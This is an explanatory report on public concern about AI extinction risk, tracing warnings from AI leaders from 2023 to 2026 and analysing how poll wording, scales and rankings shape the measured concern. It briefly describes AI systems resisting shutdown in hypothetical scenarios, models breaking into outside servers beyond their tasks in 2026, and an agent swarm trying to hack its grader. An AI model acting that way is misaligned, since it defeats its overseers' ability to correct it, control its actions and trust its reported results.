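# Public concern about AI extinction risk, and whether it should extend beyond investors and developers

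## The warnings of 2023 to 2026 and who made them

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. The worry is about as old as computing, but for most of that time it came from mathematicians and novelists. Since 2023, the heads of the largest AI companies, several of their senior researchers and some of their investors have said publicly that the technology these companies are building could kill everyone. This raises the questions of how far the public shares the concern and whether it should.

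### What extinction from AI would mean

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer (Veiga, 2026), divided the scenarios into two groups. In one, developers build a "superintelligence", a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, and lose control of it. Developers train such a system, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the goals it picks up may differ from the ones they intended. Researchers call the work of closing that gap alignment. If a misaligned system is weaker than its makers, they can switch it off and try again. A superintelligent one would have reason to prevent this, since it could not achieve its goals while switched off, and it might also have the means. People could then die as a side effect of whatever the system was pursuing, or because they stood in its way.

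In the other group, people intend the harm. A hostile state or terrorists use AI to make a weapon they could not otherwise make, such as a new pathogen. Experts have also imagined routes that could belong to either group, including manipulating governments into war and disrupting food, energy and communications networks.

Extinction means no survivors. A disease that killed most of the world's population would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be extinction. Here, "AI catastrophe" covers extinction, mass death, and a lasting loss of human control, in which people live on but no longer decide what happens to them. Because few catastrophes would kill everyone, a person can consistently think extinction very unlikely and still be badly worried about catastrophe. Speakers often fail to separate the two. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems more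 capable than their overseers, wrote in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which leaves unclear how much of the worry is about outcomes other than extinction.

Veiga found no consensus on how likely the danger is and no widely accepted estimate of when it might arrive. He quoted the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, as calling the risk of losing control "unusually ambiguous". The report found early signs of some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that would make a loss of control possible. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the disagreement is still unresolved.

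### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. The pause would not have applied to existing products or most AI research. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

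Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but no leading laboratory paused. The Future of Life Institute soon reported over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but acknowledged that someone had maliciously added false names before it tightened its checks, and that some genuine signatories did not agree with all of the text. The count is therefore only a rough guide to how many people feared extinction, and the institute also listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among its concerns.

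The second letter was a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ends by placing that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to let people who held them see how many others did too.

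This time the heads of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Many signatories did not run AI companies. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto. Both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The climate scientist Alan Robock, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the leaders of Meta had not.

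So many people could sign partly because the sentence commits them to so little. It contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the danger at 1% over a century and someone who put it at 50% over a decade could both have signed honestly. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took the possibility seriously in 2023, but poor evidence of how likely any of them thought it was.

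### September 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with a 38-page essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless governments and companies acted quickly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a smaller AI company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Some observers noted that people had switched off certain safeguards beforehand. The models had still gone beyond their assigned tasks, which is a small version of what the first group of scenarios describes.

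On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. He had done this for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Some reports incorrectly called him a safety researcher.

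Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak soberly to the press express fear in private. He thought they carried on because many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

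Much of this is Coxon's testimony about what other people believe, and he had been at Anthropic for four months. The political scientist Ian Bremmer unkindly professed surprise that Coxon had reached so firm a conclusion after what he wrongly called "six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the exchange and gave a view count of 169 million for Coxon's first post. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI.

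Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving, replied within an hour and a half. His job makes him one of the people responsible for solving the problem Coxon was describing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) printed his post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks added that concern generally rises with seniority among AI developers' staff.

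People who repeated the figure tended to leave out two qualifications. Hubinger rated the danger from existing models as low and worried instead about systems that might soon improve themselves. He also did not say how AI would cause the deaths, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Veiga attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, whose posts announcing his resignation contain no percentage. The figure is one well-placed man's judgement, and he published no calculation to support it. VandeHei and Allen, who had been interviewing company insiders for months and thought it reckless to ignore them, still called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

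Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster on a historic scale, but the essay's dated forecast is not a forecast of extinction.

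Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

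Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk both endorsed the call within hours, while the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw it as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Since the 2023 letters, some people have suspected that such warnings also serve as marketing, and this suspicion bears on whether the public believes them.

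### How polls measure concern

Pollsters cannot interview a whole country, so they question a sample and generalise from it. A representative sample matches the population in characteristics likely to affect the answers, such as age, sex, education and region. Pollsters traditionally pick people at random to get one. Many current polls instead use volunteers from online panels, selected to fit the population's profile.

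No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct the differences by weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent counts double. Weighting only corrects imbalances the pollster knows about and can measure. If people who enjoy technology are more likely to join an online panel, and the pollster doesn't know how many such people there are in the country, the weighted results will still overrepresent them.

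The margin of error describes how far a result may stray through the luck of the draw alone. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level, meaning that about 95 samples in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. With 1,100 people and an even split, which gives the widest margin, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,100) = 1.96 × 0.0151 = 0.0295, or about 3 percentage points. If the result is 50%, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 47% and 53%.

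The margin of error is larger for subgroups and for changes between polls. A subgroup of 275 people within the same poll has a margin of about 6 points, and a change between two polls of 1,100 people has to exceed roughly 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Weighting usually increases these figures a little. For volunteer panels, the margin is only an approximation because the formula assumes a random sample.

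None of this covers errors that come from the question itself, which can be far larger than 3 points on a subject like extinction. Prompted and open-ended questions can both be accurate, but they measure different things. A prompted question names the danger, for example by asking how worried the respondent is that AI will wipe out humanity. It picks up people who find the idea frightening once they hear it but had not been thinking about it. An open-ended question, such as what worries people most, shows how many bring up AI unaided. It misses the people who had not been thinking about AI, and also those who do worry about it but worry about something else more.

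Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, particularly on matters they have not thought much about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and they can detect it by splitting the sample at random and reading opposite statements to the two halves. Suppose 60% of one half agree that AI could end humanity, and 55% of the other half agree that it could not. The figures add up to 115%, which suggests that at least 15% of people would have agreed with both.

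## Polls that ask how worried people are about extinction

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity or harm people. Most respondents were worried or saw at least a moderate risk, but the share varied widely with the question, and some questions produced no majority. Results from 2026 polls ranged from 27% of voters who thought extinction from AI was likely to 73% of adults who were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. All of these figures come from prompted questions.

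### The polls of September 2026

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. The poll asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 points. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

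Politico asked how large the risk was, so Landymore's "terrified" is a guess at how people felt about it. The majority also depends on the people who answered "moderate", without whom the figure is 37%. A moderate risk that everyone dies is alarming if you take it literally, but people also pick the middle of a scale when they have no firm view. The 17% who said "almost certain" put the risk much higher than Hubinger did, at more than 10%.

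Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher figure. In its national poll of adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Many of the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned may therefore have been thinking more of terrorists or hostile governments than of a system that escapes its makers' control.

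CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) addressed the second of these fears, reporting that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That is close to the loss of control that Coxon and Amodei warned about, but "harm people" covers anything from one injury to the death of everyone. The result is evidence that people distrust autonomous AI, but only weak evidence that they fear extinction.

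### YouGov's repeated question

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans about extinction in nearly the same words since April 2023, so its results are a better guide to change than any comparison between pollsters. It asks how concerned respondents are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

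In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, YouGov found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. YouGov (2023) found a combined 43% on 20 November 2023. About a year later, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% from a survey with the same wording. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April 2026, one percentage point below the first poll three years earlier.

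Some of these movements are too small to mean much. The margin of error for a change combines the margins of the two polls:

margin of change = √( *m*₁² + *m*₂² )

YouGov gave a margin of error of about 4 points for June 2025 and 3.8 for April 2026, so the margin for the change between them is √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. The 2-point rise between those polls is well within that margin. The rise since late 2024 is 9 points, which exceeds the margin, and it happened before the events of summer and September 2026.

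Between November 2023 and April 2026, more people seem to have stopped dismissing the idea than started to fear it, which the total does not show. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%, while the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who were concerned rose from about 48% to 54%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks down the September 2026 answers by ideology. Among liberals, 61% were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

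The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the September news. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Very few of them ranked AI among their most important issues.

| Poll | When | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
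| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune and Landymore | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | Likely 27% |
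| YouGov | September 2026 | Liberals and conservatives | Concern that AI will end the human race | Concerned: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Same | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Same | Very 16%, somewhat 27% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Americans | Same | Very or somewhat 37% |
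| MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Same | Very or somewhat 36% |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Same | Very 18%, somewhat 25%, not very 24%, not at all 23%, not sure 11% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | Same, after a chance to answer "impossible" | Very 18%, somewhat 28%; impossible 10% |
| YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Same | Very 19%, somewhat 27% |

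### How the wording moves the figure

YouGov found 45% concerned in April 2026, and Quinnipiac found 73% in September. The two polls' questions differ in ways that would produce a large gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

The biggest difference is in what the polls ask people to be concerned about. YouGov describes an outcome in which AI has ended the human race. Quinnipiac describes future systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which includes dangers that people notice in time and overcome. Someone who expects a narrow escape could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and YouGov that they are not.

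Polls from 2023 suggest that most of the apparent jump in 2026 comes from the wording. In 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter regulation, found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. YouGov's figures that year for concern that AI "will cause the end" of the human race were 46% and 43%. The gap was at least 30 points, about the same as the 28 points between YouGov and Quinnipiac in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the institute asked voters what they believed, while YouGov asked all adults how concerned they were.

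The answer options also account for some of the gap. YouGov lets people say they are not sure, and 18% did so in April 2026. Quinnipiac's four answers add up to 98%, which leaves only 2% without an opinion. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split like everyone else, its figure would have been 54%, so this option could account for about 9 of the 28 points. It might account for more, because people with no settled view who have to choose may find "somewhat concerned" easiest to say.

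A middle option raises a different problem, which is whether to count it as concern. Politico's "moderate" falls between "significant" and "very small", and adding it to the higher answers raises the total from 37% to 63%. Quinnipiac's scale has no middle option, so lukewarm respondents have to choose a side, and nearly half of the 73% who said they were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned. The strongest answers are easier to interpret, and they are close in the two September polls. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, and Politico found 37% who thought the risk significant or almost certain. In April, YouGov found 18% "very concerned".

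Naming a cause also makes people more worried. In April 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any particular threat, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned that AI would end it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. These answers are not strictly consistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must fear that humanity will end. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. A specific story is easier to picture than a general category, so it seems more threatening, even though the category includes the story. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. The figure for AI soon afterwards was 4 points higher, which is in the same direction but small enough to be chance.

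Most of these questions also don't specify a time frame. In the April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. YouGov counts people worried about 2030 and people worried about 2900 equally in its total, while the warnings of September 2026 were about the next few years.

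### YouGov's redesign of 2023

The main complaint about YouGov's first poll was the order of its questions. Just before asking about extinction, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported a pause in AI development. The question about a pause quoted the Future of Life Institute's letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", which gave respondents a reason to worry before they reached the extinction question.

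YouGov responded within days by running a second poll with a different design. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. The poll first asked about the end of humanity in general, over periods from ten years to a million years. It then asked how likely AI was to end the human race, along with eight other possible causes, including pandemics, asteroids and an alien invasion. Respondents who answered that this was impossible were not asked how concerned they were.

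One in ten said that extinction by AI was impossible, and the total for concern was again 46%. This is good evidence that leading questions did not create the first result. It is weaker evidence that question order and answer options make no difference, because YouGov changed everything at once. The "impossible" option should have lowered concern, while several opening questions about the end of humanity may have raised it, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

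Pollsters can separate such effects by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. YouGov did this in the same poll when it asked about a pause. One group saw only the question, a second also saw the letter's argument for a pause, and a third saw both that argument and the critics' reply. Support ranged only from 57% to 61%, so a sentence or two of argument made little difference on that subject.

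Question order is still a problem. In the April 2026 poll, the extinction question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published. By then respondents had rated their concern about ten harms from a list that included deepfakes, surveillance and harmful weapons. They had also considered whether AI might become conscious and whether they would trust it with decisions about deadly force. YouGov has kept the wording of the extinction question the same for three years, but some of the movement in its results may come from differences in the questions that preceded it.

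### Concern, likelihood and the statement of 2023

People's concern about a threat doesn't always match how likely they think it is. In YouGov's redesigned poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern. By 2026 they seem further apart, at 27% for likelihood in The Argument's poll and 45% for concern in YouGov's, though the two polls used different samples.

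Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, measured likelihood separately, arguing that asking people how concerned they are mixes up how likely they think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get, so a person who gives it a 1% chance can reasonably be very concerned. We therefore cannot tell from a high figure for concern whether the public expects a catastrophe.

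Questions about likelihood are at least as sensitive to their format. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered a scale in words and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". That leaves at most 34% who thought it at all likely, yet 44% of YouGov's respondents that month called it at least somewhat likely. Some respondents probably use "somewhat likely" loosely, since a quarter of YouGov's sample also called extinction by alien invasion at least somewhat likely.

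Rethink Priorities ran another poll on 2 and 3 June 2023, this time asking for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited people through the survey site Prolific and used answers from 2,407 adults. Because such volunteers do not match the US population, its researchers worked out how answers varied with characteristics such as age, education, income and party. They then predicted the answers for each combination of those characteristics and weighted them by that combination's share of the population.

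The average estimate was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. The researchers estimated that 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. They warned against quoting the average on its own and doubted that respondents fully understood what different probabilities imply. The April survey supports their doubt. Most people said "not at all likely" then, but two months later half gave a chance of roughly 15% or more, so few can have had a figure in mind beforehand.

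In its June survey, Rethink Priorities also asked about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, released days earlier. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Asking whether people supported or opposed the statement produced much the same result. The low probabilities do not contradict this, because a 1% chance of everyone dying could well deserve to be a priority. However, agreeing was easy and required no commitment. In the same survey, an estimated 68% worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives only a little bit or not at all.

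### How much changed in September 2026

A pollster could attribute a rise in concern to the September news only by asking the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Politico's poll alone cannot show such a rise, because all of its respondents answered in the middle of the news. Quinnipiac repeated one of its questions, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. At the end of September, the figures were 53% and 34%. This measure barely changed over a period that included a summer of break-ins by AI models and a month of warnings from inside the companies.

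That does not settle the matter for extinction, because the two worries could move separately. A person can come to fear that AI will kill everyone in ten years and still find it useful for writing emails. YouGov's comparison by ideology does suggest a real increase among liberals, but it starts in 2023, so some of the 19-point rise probably happened well before September. The rise would also move the national figure by less. If three in ten Americans are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, that figure would go up by 0.3 × 19, or about 6 points.

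YouGov's other results from those weeks do show rising concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll taken with The Economist from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after the same warnings. Both were about the risks or impact of AI in general, so they are weak evidence about extinction in particular.

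Rethink Priorities asked its question about daily worry in mid-April 2023 and again in early June, just after the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the statement warning of extinction. The share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen at random in April, where 50% would mean no change.

The news of September 2026 was more prominent and included actual incidents, so it may have had a larger effect. But concern had already recovered from its late-2024 low by the spring, and soft and hard question wordings were already producing results about 30 points apart in 2023. The news probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between 45% and 73%.

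### Who paid for the polls

Most of the recent figures come from news organisations, a university and YouGov. Quinnipiac ran its poll with its own schools of computing and business. Politico, CBS News and The Argument published theirs as journalism. YouGov has tracked attitudes to AI on its own site for years and also polls for The Economist. News organisations have some interest in striking results, and this is easier to see in headlines than in data. One headline, for example, described a terrified majority when 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

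Groups that want AI regulated have also paid for polls. One of them, the AI Policy Institute, found in 2023 that 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 59% of adults in Rethink Priorities' survey. Among people in Rethink Priorities' survey who took a side, 69% agreed, so if the institute's poll offered no neutral answer, that alone could explain the gap, without any bias. Rethink Priorities is not disinterested either. It published its results on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, yet its estimates of public alarm are among the lowest.

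A poll's sponsor has more influence over the question than over the sample. In October 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress published a September poll of 2,000 adults, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, and gave developing nuclear or biological weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Respondents could answer yes, no or unsure, and 63% said yes. That happens to match Politico's figure from a year later, but saying that somebody could use AI for blackmail is a much weaker claim than saying that AI might kill everyone.

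## Polls that ask people to rank AI among other dangers

When pollsters ask only about AI, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans say that extinction is likely or that a threat to human survival concerns them. When pollsters ask people to choose among possible causes of extinction, fewer than one in five choose AI. When the other options are ordinary political issues, the figure can fall to 6%. These results are consistent, because a ranking question measures how AI compares with a person's other concerns. If a question allows three answers, someone who is very worried about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more dangerous will not pick AI.

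### Choosing the likeliest causes of extinction

In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 US adult citizens a list of eleven dangers and asked them to pick up to three that were most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, about the same as volcanoes and tsunamis. Two months earlier, 43% of a similar YouGov sample were concerned that AI would end the human race.

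The limit of three answers explains only part of that difference. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10% of respondents said they did not know, so the other 90% picked about 2.3 causes each. If they had all picked three, the total would have been 270, so 62 picks went unused for every 100 respondents. Each person who answered left at most two picks unused, so at least 31 in every 100 respondents could have picked another cause. Even if all 16 who chose AI were among them, at least 15 in every 100 could have added AI but did not.

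YouGov's comparison of Western countries produced similar results. Between 9% and 16% chose AI, depending on the country, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. The American figure for AI is at the top of that range.

Rethink Priorities (2023) reported a much lower figure from a stricter question. It asked 2,444 US adults in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, and estimated that 4% of Americans would choose AI and 42% nuclear war. AI came last of the five dangers named, behind a pandemic at 8%. Respondents could give only one answer, so the poll did not record their second choices, and the gap between this 4% and the higher 2025 figure does not show that concern quadrupled.

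In YouGov's redesigned poll of April 2023, respondents rated their concern about each danger separately, and at least four other causes of extinction still concerned more people than AI did. The ranking format makes the percentages for AI small, but it does not cause AI's middling position.

### Naming causes without a list

Open-ended questions put AI at a further disadvantage, because respondents have to think of it themselves. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked adults in Britain to list three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It kept 1,452 people's answers after quality checks. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked its work by hand, and weighted the results to match the British adult population.

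An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people an open-ended question about extinction by 2100, and reported that 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI.

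In 2023, 17% of British respondents picked AI from a list YouGov gave them, roughly double the share who named it in Rethink Priorities' open-ended survey. Climate change showed the reverse pattern, with 38% picking it from YouGov's list and 58% naming it without one. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's gave about two, so most causes should have scored higher in the open-ended survey, but AI scored lower. The researchers suggested that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

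Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of Americans offers a rough check on the second possibility. Respondents guessed how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people who hide an embarrassing opinion will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. Embarrassment could explain the gap, but so could a tendency to overestimate how many people hold an unusual view. The heads of the largest AI companies have now voiced the same fear for years, so it is probably less embarrassing to mention. These open-ended results all predate September 2026, and more people might name AI today.

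| Survey | When | Respondents | Task | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Pick up to three causes from a list | 16% | 55% |
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Name three causes, no list | 9% | 42%, including other weapons of mass destruction |
| YouGov, reported by Rethink Priorities | 2023 | British public | Pick up to three causes from a list | 17% | 55% |
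| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Pick the single likeliest cause from a list | 4% | 42% |

### The 2026 survey of fears

A recent edition of an annual survey by Chapman University in California appears to rank AI much higher, but it has little to do with extinction. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, reported that fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one's illness or death. The two AI fears in the top ten were AI "harming the political process" and AI "hurting the economy", according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The Marketplace presenter nevertheless responded with a remark about AI destroying the world.

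The survey questioned 1,221 adults online in April 2026. According to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, 51.9% feared that AI would harm politics, 51.8% feared a loved one becoming seriously ill and 50.6% feared a loved one dying. The first two figures differ by about one person. Fewer people, 49.7%, feared that AI would hurt the economy.

Chapman University's survey covers more than 90 fears and ranks them by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid of each, according to *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). A respondent can be very afraid of all of them, so the method is closer to a long series of direct questions than to YouGov's limited choice. This helps to explain why the AI figures are near 50%.

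AI also ranks in the top ten in large part because other fears declined. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 58.9% feared a loved one's serious illness and 55.3% a loved one's death. A year later, these figures were about 7 and 5 points lower. The tenth-ranked fear in 2025, government tracking of personal data, was at 52.7%, so the 51.9% that put AI third in 2026 would not have made the top ten in 2025. The 2025 list included a different AI fear, that it would replace people in the workforce, at 49.2%. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned in a statement quoted by Tangermann that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story", because many fears had fallen while others rose.

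Chapman collected its data in spring 2026, before the break-ins by AI models that summer and the warnings of September. The results are good evidence that about half of Americans feared what AI might do to politics and the economy at that time, but they cannot show how people reacted to the warnings.

### AI among political issues

A voter can believe something is dangerous without letting it affect their vote. Political scientists use the term salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name their one or two most important issues. The Argument asked for the top two in its poll from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Jain reported that 6% named AI as a top issue, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name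 AI.

These three figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

In The Argument's poll, about 7% of voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction (2 in 27) made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). If the belief and the priority were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters (27% × 6%) would have been in both groups, which is close to the 2% the poll found. Expecting extinction seems to have made people only slightly more likely to prioritize AI. About two thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

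The Argument reported whole percentages, so with rounding, the share of voters in both groups could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. At 3%, believers would be nearly three times as likely as other voters to name AI, but almost nine in ten believers would still have put two other issues first.

The Argument's headline said that these voters "don't care", but the poll shows only that AI was not among their top two issues. A voter who puts living costs first, health care second and AI third still cares about AI.

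Polls published since September suggest that the order has not changed much. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities at the end of October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the polling centre AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. AI may still have become more important to voters after the warnings, since its 6% could have doubled or tripled and remained far behind the economy.

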